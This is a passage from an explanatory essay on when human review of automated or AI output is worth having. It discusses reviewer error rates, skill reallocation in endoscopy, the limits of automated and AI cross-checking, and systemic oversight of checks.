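where *e* is the share of results that are wrong when they reach the reviewer, *c* is the share of wrong results the reviewer corrects, and *a* is the share of good results the reviewer spoils. In this example, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 1 good result in 5,000 for the review to be worth having. The better the automated check, the harder that is. The formula counts all errors as equal, however, and a reviewer who catches one fatal mistake may be worth having even if they add several trivial ones.

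Some skills may also not be worth preserving. Van de Sande and colleagues describe the change in endoscopy as "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators. If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can give more attention to seeing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to remove. This argument is reasonable where the tool is reliable and something else, not necessarily a person, can take over if it fails. A team whose new program breaks can go back to the old version, provided it kept a copy and the fault has not already done damage. A hospital cannot undo a wrong dose this way, so someone or something has to catch the error before the dose is given.

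Automated checking works best when people can state exactly what a correct result is. A computer can verify that a column of figures adds up, or that two programs give the same output, more reliably than a tired reviewer. It cannot determine whether the client needed the calculation. A second AI system can attempt such judgements, but it may miss the same problems as the first, particularly if both were trained on similar data.

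Someone also has to choose the checks and notice when they no longer fit the work. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people follow a system's results over days or weeks and change the system instead of correcting individual outputs. It requires far fewer people than reading every output, but they have to know the task well enough to see when a test measures the wrong thing.
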